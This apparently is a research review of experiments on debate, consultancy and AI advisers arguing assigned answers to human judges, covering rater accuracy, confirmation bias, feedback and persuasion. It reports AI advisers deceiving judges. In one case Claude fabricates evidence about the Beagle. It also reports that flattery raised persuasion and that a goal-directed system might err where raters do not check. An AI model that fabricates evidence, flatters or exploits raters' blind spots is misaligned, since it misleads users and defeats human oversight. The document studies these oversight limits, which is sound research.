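The gap between 48.8% and 57.6% could easily be chance, because the percentages imply only about 80 people in the consultancy group and 92 in the debate group. The debate group also started lower, so it had more room to improve. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* also found that debate outperformed consultancy, on claims about COVID-19.

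The consultancy result also doesn't show how many people the consultant misled. Judges would be right about half of the time whether they believed every consultant, because half of the consultants were right, or ignored every consultant, because their starting accuracy was about half. A mixture of the two kinds of judge would give the same result. Only the rates at which judges accepted right and wrong answers could distinguish these cases.

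The result suggests that a judge gains little from a strong adviser who can argue either side equally well and offers no evidence that the judge can check. Bayes' rule predicts this when right and wrong answers look equally convincing. But the people, questions and argument lengths also differed from those in the earlier experiments, so the missing quotes are only one possible explanation for the lower accuracy.

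Most of the evidence on human judges in consultancy still comes from the older experiments. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a paper on how people can check a language model's answers, bases its account of consultancy on work from 2023 and 2024.

### Advisers who choose their own side

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) argues that some comparisons make consultancy artificially weak by forcing the adviser to defend an answer it would not endorse. The paper favors open consultancy, in which the adviser chooses its own answer.

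This is a fair objection to consultancy as a picture of everyday AI use. Most systems are right more than half of the time, so judges used to a 50% error rate would be too suspicious of them. Suppose judges accepted 88% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, as they did with human consultants, from a system that was right 90% of the time. They would decide correctly in about 85% of cases, while someone who accepted everything would do so in 90%. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, accepting everything is better once the system is right more than about 83% of the time.

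Open consultancy could also make wrong answers harder for judges to spot. Judges caught GPT-4 partly because it argued badly for the wrong answers it was assigned. A system that has reached a wrong answer by itself, or has learned that raters like it, may argue for it as fluently as for a right one. Judges would see fewer wrong answers, but they might not have the signs that helped them catch GPT-4.

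## Debate and assistance experiments that test the limits of a cautious judge

The judges in those experiments mostly had no opinion on the questions, could follow the arguments and were in no hurry. Many raters lack at least one of these advantages. They may already hold beliefs about the subject, have only a minute or two, or know too little to check what an adviser tells them.

### Judges who already hold an opinion

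In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Salman Rahman and colleagues asked people with firm views to judge claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Judges were 4 to 10 percentage points more accurate after a debate between two AI advisers than after consulting a single adviser. The advantage was larger for the COVID-19 claims.

The researchers selected 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics from 650 people surveyed about COVID-19. The sceptics believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks did not work. Each judge read a claim, for instance that homemade masks block less than surgical ones, marked it true or false, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The judge answered again after three rounds of discussion with GPT-4o. The AI advisers could cite factual sources and misinformation, but judges could not look at the sources.

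Before the discussion, judges read guidelines on how to engage with and interpret the arguments. The researchers' description of this procedure does not mention telling judges that a lone adviser's side was chosen at random. These judges were therefore probably less well warned than Michael and colleagues' judges, who had played the dishonest adviser themselves. The debate format, however, made it obvious that one adviser was wrong.

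| Judges | Accuracy with one adviser, before → after | Accuracy with two advisers, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 63.4% → 55.9% | 64.2% → 71.1% |
| Sceptical | 59.3% → 64.3% | 62.0% → 69.0% |
| All | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |

After the discussion, mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate with two advisers than with one. The difference for sceptics was 4.7 points, which could be chance (p = 0.2).

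Mainstream judges corrected their own mistakes about equally often in debates and consultancies, in roughly 15% of sessions. The second adviser in a debate mainly helped them keep right answers, which they gave up in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies.

In a debate, a judge who starts with the wrong answer also hears someone defend it. Among judges who were initially highly confident in a wrong answer, 42% changed to the right answer after consultancy and 33% after debate, though this difference was not significant.

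#### When the adviser agreed with the judge

The published results for consultancy can be rearranged to show how often judges accepted right and wrong advice.

| Judge and adviser | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream judge, adviser agreed | 91% | 91% |
| Sceptical judge, adviser agreed | 88% | 72% |
| Mainstream judge, adviser disagreed | 78% | 61% |
| Sceptical judge, adviser disagreed | 72% | 39% |
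| All consultancies | 84% | 63% |

When the adviser supported what they already thought, mainstream judges accepted its answer equally often whether it was right or wrong. Sceptics accepted wrong advice less often in both situations, but the two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy (p = 0.11).

Judges switched to the adviser's answer in 60% of the sessions where the adviser contradicted them, and in half of those where the adviser was also wrong. These figures fit poorly with Rahman and colleagues' claim that disagreement frequently triggered resistance. People with firm views on the pandemic may not have firm views on a specific claim, such as whether men develop more antibodies than women.

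Across all consultancies, the COVID-19 judges had a discrimination (d′) of about 0.67 and a threshold (c) of about −0.66, compared with 1.43 and −0.46 for Michael and colleagues' judges with human consultants. The COVID-19 judges were worse at telling good advice from bad and more inclined to accept advice. But they had no verified quotes to rely on, so their beliefs may not explain the whole difference.

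Debate also made judges' confidence more accurate. If confidence counts as positive when the answer is right and negative when it is wrong, debate moved both groups about 15 points towards the truth. Consultancy, in which judges talked to one adviser, moved mainstream judges 12.6 points away from it (p = 0.05) and sceptics 6.9 points towards it, which was not significant. The Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, where lower is better. Someone who always reported 50% would score 0.25, so judges' confidence after consultancy was less accurate than a constant 50%.

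Selection and practice could account for part of debate's advantage over consultancy. All the judges did the consultancy sessions first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Judges started both kinds of session with similar accuracy, so those in the debates did not know much more about the claims, but they may have been better at weighing arguments.

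The experiment by Carro and colleagues avoided this problem because each person had only one session. About half the participants began with a false general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. Debate improved accuracy, while consultancy raised people's confidence without improving their accuracy.

### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues let people question a language model freely while answering difficult multiple-choice questions, to test whether the two together did better than either alone. Some questions tested factual knowledge, and others were about long stories that people had only five minutes to consult. People with the model outperformed both unaided people and the model by itself. Bowman and colleagues suggested that strategies such as cross-examining the model had helped.

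*Confirmation bias*, by Gabriel Recchia and colleagues, reanalyses the transcripts and proposes a less encouraging explanation. On the factual questions, people who answered correctly had sent the model fewer messages on average than those who answered incorrectly (4.5 against 5.6), and those who had sent none did best. This suggests that many people relied on their own knowledge when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted what the model told them.

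The evidence for this is indirect. People probably asked more about harder questions, so long conversations could be correlated with wrong answers even if the questioning helped. The explanation also doesn't cover the stories, where hardly anyone could have known the answer beforehand and the number of messages was unrelated to accuracy.

Still, the strategy could produce impressive results without any ability to spot a model's errors. Suppose a person knows the answers to a share k of the questions, and the model is right on a share m of every kind of question. Then

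accuracy of the pair = k + (1 − k)m

gain over the model alone = k(1 − m)

If the person knows 40% of the answers (k) and the model gets 70% right (m), the pair scores 82%, 12 points better than the model alone. If the model improves to 95%, the gain shrinks to 2 points. If the questions also get harder, so that the person knows only 5% of the answers, the gain is a quarter of a point.

The entire gain comes from errors the person could have corrected without help. On all other questions, the false positive rate is 100%. As models improve, more of their remaining errors will likely be on those questions. A model trained on such a person's ratings would get the same approval for right and wrong answers to those questions, even if its overall score looked good.

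### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions that few participants could answer unaided. The two-choice questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language.

In the preliminary experiment, 192 people discussed their questions with GPT-3.5, and half of them also saw a short model-written argument for each answer. Neither group did better than the model alone, which was right 75% of the time. People who saw the arguments were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model's score, and those who did not see them were right 69% of the time, which was significantly lower.

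People had much more time in the main experiment. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each judged GPT-4's answers to 48 questions, researching each one online for about 20 minutes. All of them were given a general warning that the answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Half also received six research suggestions for each question, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

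GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Participants were right on 74% without the suggestions and 73% with them, so their research left them no more accurate than if they had accepted every GPT-4 answer without checking it. Their confidence in GPT-4's answer generally rose after the research, even when the answer was wrong. It rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research helped somewhat, but it seldom exposed an error.

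One participant wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be correct. This reasoning has some merit. Suppose a rater starts out 75% sure that an answer is correct, and her research would expose half of all wrong answers. If she finds nothing wrong, she should become 86% sure. But her confidence drops to zero for the wrong answers she exposes, so her average confidence in wrong answers falls from 75% to 43%.

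On average, the participants became more confident in wrong answers after investigating them. This cannot happen to an ideal rater who interprets her findings correctly, whatever her starting confidence. The participants either gave too much weight to evidence that supported the answer (confirmation bias) or overestimated their chances of finding an error. However, only 12 of the 48 answers were wrong, and a few with especially misleading search results could have affected the average.

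The research suggestions did not reduce the rise in confidence when GPT-4 was wrong, but they did reduce it when GPT-4 was right. An expert reviewed the six suggestions for each wrong answer and judged that, on average, only 39% would lead a non-expert towards the truth. Even among the suggestions GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the share was 55%. Participants knew they should be suspicious of some answers and had time to investigate, but they still didn't know which part of an answer to check.

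### Early debates under time pressure

The first experiments on debate with human judges found no benefit. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave 194 online workers 90 seconds to choose between two answers about a story of about 5,000 words. Over three rounds, the workers alternated between seeing only the story, the story with short extracts supporting each answer, and the story with the extracts and a written argument for each side. Professional writers wrote the arguments and earned a larger bonus when a worker believed a wrong one.

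Workers did best with the extracts alone. Adding arguments did not help, even though everyone could see that one of the two arguments had to be misleading. Workers voted slightly more often for longer arguments, although right and wrong arguments did not differ in length.

In a follow-up survey of 91 workers, 21 said they had mistrusted the arguments and ignored them, either from the start or after some had misled them. These 21 were no more accurate than the workers who used the arguments. This is only a correlation, but we would expect it if suspicion kept people from being misled by bad arguments and also from being helped by good ones.

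*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a rebuttal to each argument and raised the time limit to five minutes. The 16 judges, chosen for their accuracy in a pilot, could now also decline to answer. At first, the bonuses made answering worthwhile for judges who were at least 60% confident. The researchers later raised this threshold to 75% and reminded judges that abstaining was far better than being wrong. The table shows their judgements after the rebuttals.

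| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracts only, answer if 60% sure | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| With arguments and rebuttals, answer if 60% sure | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| Extracts only, answer if 75% sure | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| With arguments and rebuttals, answer if 75% sure | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

The arguments again made no significant difference to accuracy. The new bonuses and the reminder made judges more cautious. When judges had arguments to read, their share of wrong answers fell by 7.4 points and their share of right answers fell by 7.5 points. Abstaining was probably still worthwhile under those bonuses, and the answers judges did give were right somewhat more often.

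Debate looked better once Michael and colleagues, and later Khan and colleagues, hid the story from the judges and gave advisers more rounds to answer each other. Advisers had information that judges could not get by skimming, and judges could ask for what was missing. The researchers also compared debate mainly with a lone adviser who was wrong half the time, an easier baseline to beat than a set of well-chosen extracts. Because the experiments differed in all these ways, the later successes are compatible with the early failures.

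### When an opponent can find the error

A judge who has only been warned must look for the error alone, but in a debate an opponent can point it out. In one case, a debater quoted the only line about the invoice that a dishonest consultant had left out. This works only if the opponent knows where the error is and the judge recognises it once shown.

The same condition applies to critics, because a critic who is no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers adds more text to read but no new evidence. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the critic examines an answer that another model has chosen freely, so it acts more like a checker than an opposing advocate. According to Carro and colleagues, that research found that debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

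Even a capable critic can fail if the argument is too complex. Beth Barnes described this problem, called obfuscated arguments, in 2020. A dishonest debater presents a long chain of plausible steps, at least one of which is false. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is wrong without being able to say which step fails. If one of 50 steps is false and the honest debater has to pick one at random for the judge to examine, she exposes the error 2% of the time. The judge can't reject every long argument that an opponent disputes, since a dishonest opponent would dispute the sound ones too. In 2025 work cited by Carro and colleagues, theorists proposed a form of debate intended to reduce this problem, but none of the experiments with human judges described here tests it.

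Adding an opponent can also mislead a judge when both sides are wrong. Elasky and Nakasako had two models propose and defend their own solutions to coding problems, apparently with another AI model as the judge. When both solutions were wrong, the judge's verdicts were right 11% of the time after a debate and 62% after consultancy. Elasky and Nakasako think the judge saw two confident opponents and assumed one must be correct. Human judges might make this mistake less often, but the experiments with people did not test this because one of the two answers was always right.

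### When more time helps

Extra time helps if people can spend it on a source they understand, such as the stories behind the QuALITY questions. In a pilot for the one-turn experiment, raising the time limit from 60 to 120 seconds helped more when workers had only the story than when they also had arguments to read. The participants who researched law and surgery had 20 minutes per question, but many lacked the background to recognise a decisive fact.

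More time with a one-sided adviser may even do harm. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that a full consultancy led to much more false agreement than the adviser's opening statement alone. The judges were again apparently AIs.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* provides a way to calculate how much repeated checking can help. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Suppose the checks are independent. If a false claim survives each check 30% of the time, counting both kinds of failure, it survives four checks less than 1% of the time. If it survives each check 95% of the time, as it might when a non-expert searches the web for a point of evidence law, it survives all four 81% of the time.

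Asking several people is another way to add checks. When Carro and colleagues combined the separate votes of people who had read debates, accuracy rose from 43% before the debate to 63% after. Letting people discuss their verdicts after a debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63% before the discussion and 62% after. Combining votes helps most when people make different mistakes, but raters who all lack the same piece of evidence are likely to make the same mistake.

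## Experiments on repeated advice, with and without answer feedback

People who can't check an adviser's answer may still be able to judge the adviser by whether its earlier answers were right. An adviser that is always wrong should soon lose its influence if people find out that it was wrong. Raters usually don't find out, so it matters whether people can learn to distrust a bad adviser without seeing the correct answers.

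### Five conversations with one adviser

Jones and colleagues studied this in four experiments. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. One question was whether the water level in a pool rises or falls when someone moves a rock from a floating canoe into the water. Many of the correct answers were counterintuitive, and participants got about half the questions right, no better than guessing.

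They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. In Experiment 1 the adviser was GPT-4.5, which was instructed to argue for an assigned answer and allowed to lie. During the first four conversations, the adviser was always right for some participants, right half the time for others, and always wrong for the rest. After each conversation, participants received answer feedback, meaning they learned the correct answer.

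In the fifth conversation, the adviser always contradicted the participant, whatever its record, and was right about half the time. The participant had felt unsure about the question, with an average confidence of 21%.

Everyone had read a general caution that the adviser "may not always be correct" and a request to think critically. The instructions did not mention that the adviser was an AI or that it would argue for one side. Jones and colleagues quote the caution only for Experiment 1, but they say the other experiments followed the same procedure apart from listed changes, so later participants presumably read it too. No group went without the caution, so the experiments can't show whether it helped.

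The table shows how often participants switched to the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation. Experiment 2 was the same as Experiment 1 except that participants received no feedback.

| Adviser's record in the first four conversations | With feedback (Experiment 1) | Without feedback (Experiment 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half of the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

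Some people would have switched anyway, because they had been close to guessing. Jones and colleagues estimate that someone with confidence c in her first answer would switch by chance this often:

chance of switching = (1 − c) / 2

By chance, someone who is certain would never switch, and someone with no idea would switch half of the time. For the unsure participants in Experiment 1, this chance rate averaged about 40%. Even after four wrong answers in a row, the adviser persuaded significantly more people than that.

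Feedback reduced the always-wrong adviser's influence. When it contradicted participants, it persuaded them 56% of the time in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. Its success rate rose again to 61% in the fifth, probably because the first four conversations had been about answers that participants felt sure of and the fifth was not.

An ideal participant would have been much more sceptical. If she started by treating every error rate as equally likely, then after seeing the adviser get four out of four answers wrong, she should give the next one a one-in-six chance of being right. Since she also leans slightly towards her own answer, she should lower that chance to about 12%, and so should almost never switch to the adviser's answer.

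The 61% also combines right and wrong answers. The published figures imply that when the adviser had been wrong in all four earlier conversations, people accepted roughly three-quarters of its wrong answers in the fifth, but only about half of its right ones. When it had always been right before, they accepted 96% of its wrong answers. These shares are rough because each is based on about two dozen conversations or fewer, but they give no sign that four rounds of feedback taught people to recognise a wrong answer. Feedback seems to have made people warier of the adviser's answers in general, including the right ones.

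Without feedback, participants followed the adviser equally often whatever its record, and its success at persuading them did not change systematically over the first four conversations. They still had some sense of its quality, rating the always-right adviser 3.0 and the always-wrong one 4.0 on a seven-point scale of how often it had been wrong.

### Talking people out of a right answer

Experiments 1 and 2 took place at different times, so Experiment 3 assigned feedback at random. Its 420 participants had an adviser that was either always right or always wrong in the first four rounds. The last question was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. The share of people who switched is therefore a false positive rate, which would be about 3% by chance. Half the participants had conversations with the adviser,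 while the others saw only a one-line hint that named its answer without giving reasons.

| Format | Wrong answer accepted after an always-right record | Wrong answer accepted after an always-wrong record |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, without feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, without feedback | 19% | 16% |

Without feedback, an adviser that had been wrong four times out of four persuaded 48% of people to abandon a correct answer they were sure of. The adviser that had always been right persuaded 38%, and the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.35).

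Feedback cut acceptance of a wrong answer from 48% to 21% when the adviser had always been wrong, but raised it from 38% to 67% when the adviser had always been right until then. With about 50 people in each group, chance would not easily produce either change. Averaged over the two advisers, people accepted the wrong answer 44% of the time with feedback and 43% without it.

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI advisers starts high and is lost rather than gained. That fits Experiment 1, where people sided with the always-right adviser in 80% of disagreements from the start. It fits Experiment 3 less well, because a confirmed record of right answers appears to make people much easier to mislead when they have a firm opinion of their own.

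### Why people did not notice unaided

Participants without feedback did resist wrong answers to some extent. In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, they gave in to a contradicting adviser 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. With hints there was no such difference (25% and 32%), so something in the conversations must have helped participants tell right answers from wrong ones, even though conversations also led them to accept more wrong answers than hints did. But they didn't carry their doubts over to the next question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

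Earlier research had found that people can sometimes judge an adviser without feedback. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, proposed that people do this by using their own confidence. If you are certain of an answer, anyone who contradicts it is probably wrong, so you can trust that person less in future. In the first experiment, 46 participants judged which of two boxes held more dots and heard advice from four virtual advisers. Participants learned to value the more accurate advisers whether or not they received feedback.

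This method depends on how often people are right themselves. If a is the person's accuracy and b is the adviser's, and their errors are independent, then

agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

Someone who is right 70% of the time will agree with a perfect adviser 70% of the time and with an always-wrong one 30% of the time, which is a noticeable difference, but someone who is right half the time will agree with each adviser half the time.

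Jones and colleagues deliberately put their participants in this second position. Each participant had confidently answered two of the first four questions correctly and two incorrectly, so every adviser agreed with her exactly twice. Her confidence in her own answers therefore could not help her judge the adviser's quality. This makes their results without feedback close to a worst case, though a realistic one for raters who judge answers on subjects that regularly mislead them.

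People who judge advisers by agreement also overrate those who share their mistakes, a problem Pescetelli and Yeung studied in two further experiments. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that people judge AI by agreement too. When people had no information about a model's performance, their reliance on it depended on how often it agreed with them on questions where they felt confident. This would increase reliance on a sycophantic system, because it agrees with people's confident mistakes as readily as with their correct answers.

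### A quiz with money at stake

Jones and colleagues did not pay for correct answers, and more motivated people might have been harder to fool. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) offered £10 bonuses to the most accurate participants in an online quiz. The 888 quiz takers each answered ten two-choice questions on general knowledge and short-term forecasts. Some worked alone. Others chatted about each question with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human partner, who could also earn a bonus for being persuasive. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the partner to argue for the right or the wrong answer.

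Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and that its input "may or may not be helpful". They did not learn how often the partner would mislead them, and they saw the correct answers only at the end. Everyone received the same caution, as in the experiments by Jones and colleagues.

| Partner | Quiz takers correct when the partner argued for the right answer | Quiz takers correct when the partner argued for the wrong answer |
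|---|---|---|
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

People working alone were right 70.2% of the time. Compared with that, Claude's arguments for wrong answers lowered quiz takers' accuracy by about 15 percentage points, twice as much as human partners' did, and its arguments for right answers raised it by about 12. Claude was right half of the time, so quiz takers averaged about 69%, roughly the same as people working alone. Claude would have had to be right more than about 55% of the time to raise their average accuracy, assuming people responded in the same way to an adviser with a different record.

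Claude sometimes made up evidence for wrong answers. To persuade a quiz taker that Darwin did not sail on the *Beagle*, for example, it wrote that the *Beagle* had been Captain Cook's ship and claimed to remember studying this in a history class.

In a follow-up experiment with DeepSeek v3, wrong arguments lowered accuracy from 75.3% to 57.8%, and right arguments raised it to 83.6%.

#### Influence that faded without feedback

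Claude became less persuasive over the quiz, mainly when its answers were wrong. Agreement with its wrong answers fell by 1.6 percentage points per question, or about 14 points between the first question and the tenth. Agreement with its right answers fell by a statistically insignificant 0.5 points per question. DeepSeek showed the same pattern, while human partners remained equally persuasive throughout.

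People rejected more wrong answers and hardly any more right ones, which is what a good warning would achieve. They did this without answer feedback, apparently because quiz takers sometimes knew the answer. Liu and colleagues looked at people who had stayed at least 80% confident in a right answer while Claude argued against it. Overall agreement with Claude was 72.6% before such an episode and 60.5% afterwards. Part of this drop could be due to selection, because someone who knows enough to catch one wrong answer will probably catch others. But the same comparison for human partners showed almost no drop (60.0% to 59.1%), so selection is unlikely to explain all of it.

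The difference also does not seem to come from a special distrust of machines. At the end of the quiz, 91% of those who had chatted with Claude identified it as an AI, but so did about half of those with a human partner. People who mistook their human partner for an AI agreed with that partner about as often as people who recognised theirs as human. Liu and colleagues suggest that the AI's style played a part, because its repeated phrases and constructions made the attempt to persuade more obvious over time.

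The two sets of results are fairly consistent. Quiz takers were right 70% of the time on their own, so they could sometimes catch a misleading partner, whereas Jones and colleagues' participants were right only half the time. The quiz also had twice as many rounds. At the rate of decline seen with Claude, agreement with wrong answers would fall by only about six points over five questions, which Jones and colleagues could easily have missed. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people revise a judgement after an AI's recommendation, also gave no feedback and found no learning overall.

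### What persuaded people

In Experiment 4, Jones and colleagues compared GPT-5 with human advisers. The participants were American adults recruited online, and all received feedback. Across all five conversations, they ended up choosing GPT-5's assigned answer 83% of the time and a human adviser's 65% of the time. In the last conversation, they chose GPT-5's assigned answer 90% of the time if it had always been right before and 55% of the time if it had been right half the time. A good record made little difference for human advisers, whose figures were 51% and 45%.

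One plausible reason is that human advisers often explained right answers badly. In 35% of the conversations in which they argued for the right answer, they made false statements, such as that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. GPT-5's messages were about four times as long and rarely contained errors when its answer was right. The comparison with hints also supports this explanation. In Experiment 3, conversations persuaded 42% of people to accept the wrong answer, while hints persuaded 17%.

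Being right helped the AI advisers only a little. Jones and colleagues pooled the first and last conversations in which an AI contradicted the participant, excluding those in which the AI's record revealed whether it was right. The AI won 81% of these when it was right and 71% when it was wrong. In their model, this gap grows with the participant's prior confidence, from about 1 percentage point at 50% confidence to about 17 points at 90%. Confidence helped people who were right resist the AI, but made much less difference to people who were wrong. However, 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were incorrect, so confidence was not a dependable guide to accuracy.

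Some of that small advantage came from conversations in which the AI adviser abandoned its assigned answer. Advisers did this in 8% of the conversations in which the answer was wrong, and in only one of the 1,467 in which it was right. Without those conversations, the advantage of being right fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053). All of them involved GPT-4.5. GPT-5 never abandoned its answer in 702 conversations, so people can't count on newer models to give up a wrong answer.

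Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with persuasion. When an AI adviser contradicted a participant, the odds that it would persuade her were about 1.5 times as high if it complimented her intelligence or reasoning. Because a chatbot might flatter people more once they start to agree, Jones and colleagues also analysed its first message alone, accounting for how the participant had opened the conversation. In that analysis, the odds were 2.5 times as high with flattery. This fits the evidence from personal disputes that flattery influences people's judgement, but the experiment did not randomise the compliments. GPT-5 was also very persuasive even though it flattered participants in only 8% of comparable conversations, against 40% for GPT-4.5.

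Participants' self-rated knowledge of a subject did not predict resistance. Those who enjoyed effortful thinking more were slightly harder to persuade, by about four percentage points per standard deviation.

### Mistaken or misleading?

After the conversations, participants rated how likely it was that the adviser "made errors or had incorrect information" and how likely it was that someone had instructed it to argue for a wrong answer. In Experiment 1, the always-wrong adviser scored 5.7 out of 7 for errors and 5.9 for instructions. Each of the other advisers also received nearly equal scores on the two questions. Jones and colleagues conclude that people are poor at distinguishing ignorance from malice.

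The ratings support this only weakly. The two explanations were compatible, so someone who was sure that the adviser was lying could reasonably also agree that it had given incorrect information. Participants also had little evidence of whether the adviser was lying. An honest adviser that guessed would get all four two-choice questions wrong one time in 16, and an honest adviser might do worse than chance on questions chosen to defeat intuition. In Experiment 3, people without feedback rated the always-wrong adviser as more likely than the always-right one to have had misleading instructions, but they still accepted the always-wrong adviser's final answer 48% of the time.

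The two faults call for different precautions. Honest mistakes will tend to fall on hard questions, so a rater can concentrate her checks there. But a system with an aim of its own will be wrong wherever that serves the aim, possibly on easy questions that she would otherwise accept without checking. She can't tell which kind of system she is dealing with from a record of its right and wrong answers.

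### How far this applies to raters

Several features of these experiments probably made people easier to persuade than professional raters would be. Participants could not look anything up. Conversations in Experiment 1 averaged 1.2 minutes, although five minutes were available. The first three experiments used psychology undergraduates at a single American university. Experiment 4 had no group without feedback, so the finding that people fail to learn without feedback rests entirely on those students. The advisers also had instructions to deceive, whereas most chatbots are not designed to give wrong answers.

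Raters are worse off in another respect, because they seldom learn the correct answer after each judgement. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) withheld feedback from its participants because feedback in real professional settings is often absent or late.

A company could give raters some feedback by mixing in questions with known answers and showing them the results. Experiment 3 suggests that this is risky. Training can most easily make a system accurate on the questions that developers can check. Raters would see it answer those correctly, and might then accept its wrong answers to other questions more readily than if they had received no feedback.

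A track record is also hard to build when the adviser keeps changing. Training produces a series of slightly different models, and raters may not know which one wrote an answer, as in Wen and colleagues' experiment. When raters compare two answers from the same model, its record gives them no reason to prefer either.

The quiz results are more encouraging for raters who know the subject. They can catch some errors themselves, and in the quiz, catching some errors was enough to make people reject more wrong answers without rejecting many more right ones. Raters who know too little to catch any errors would need someone else to tell them that the system had been wrong.
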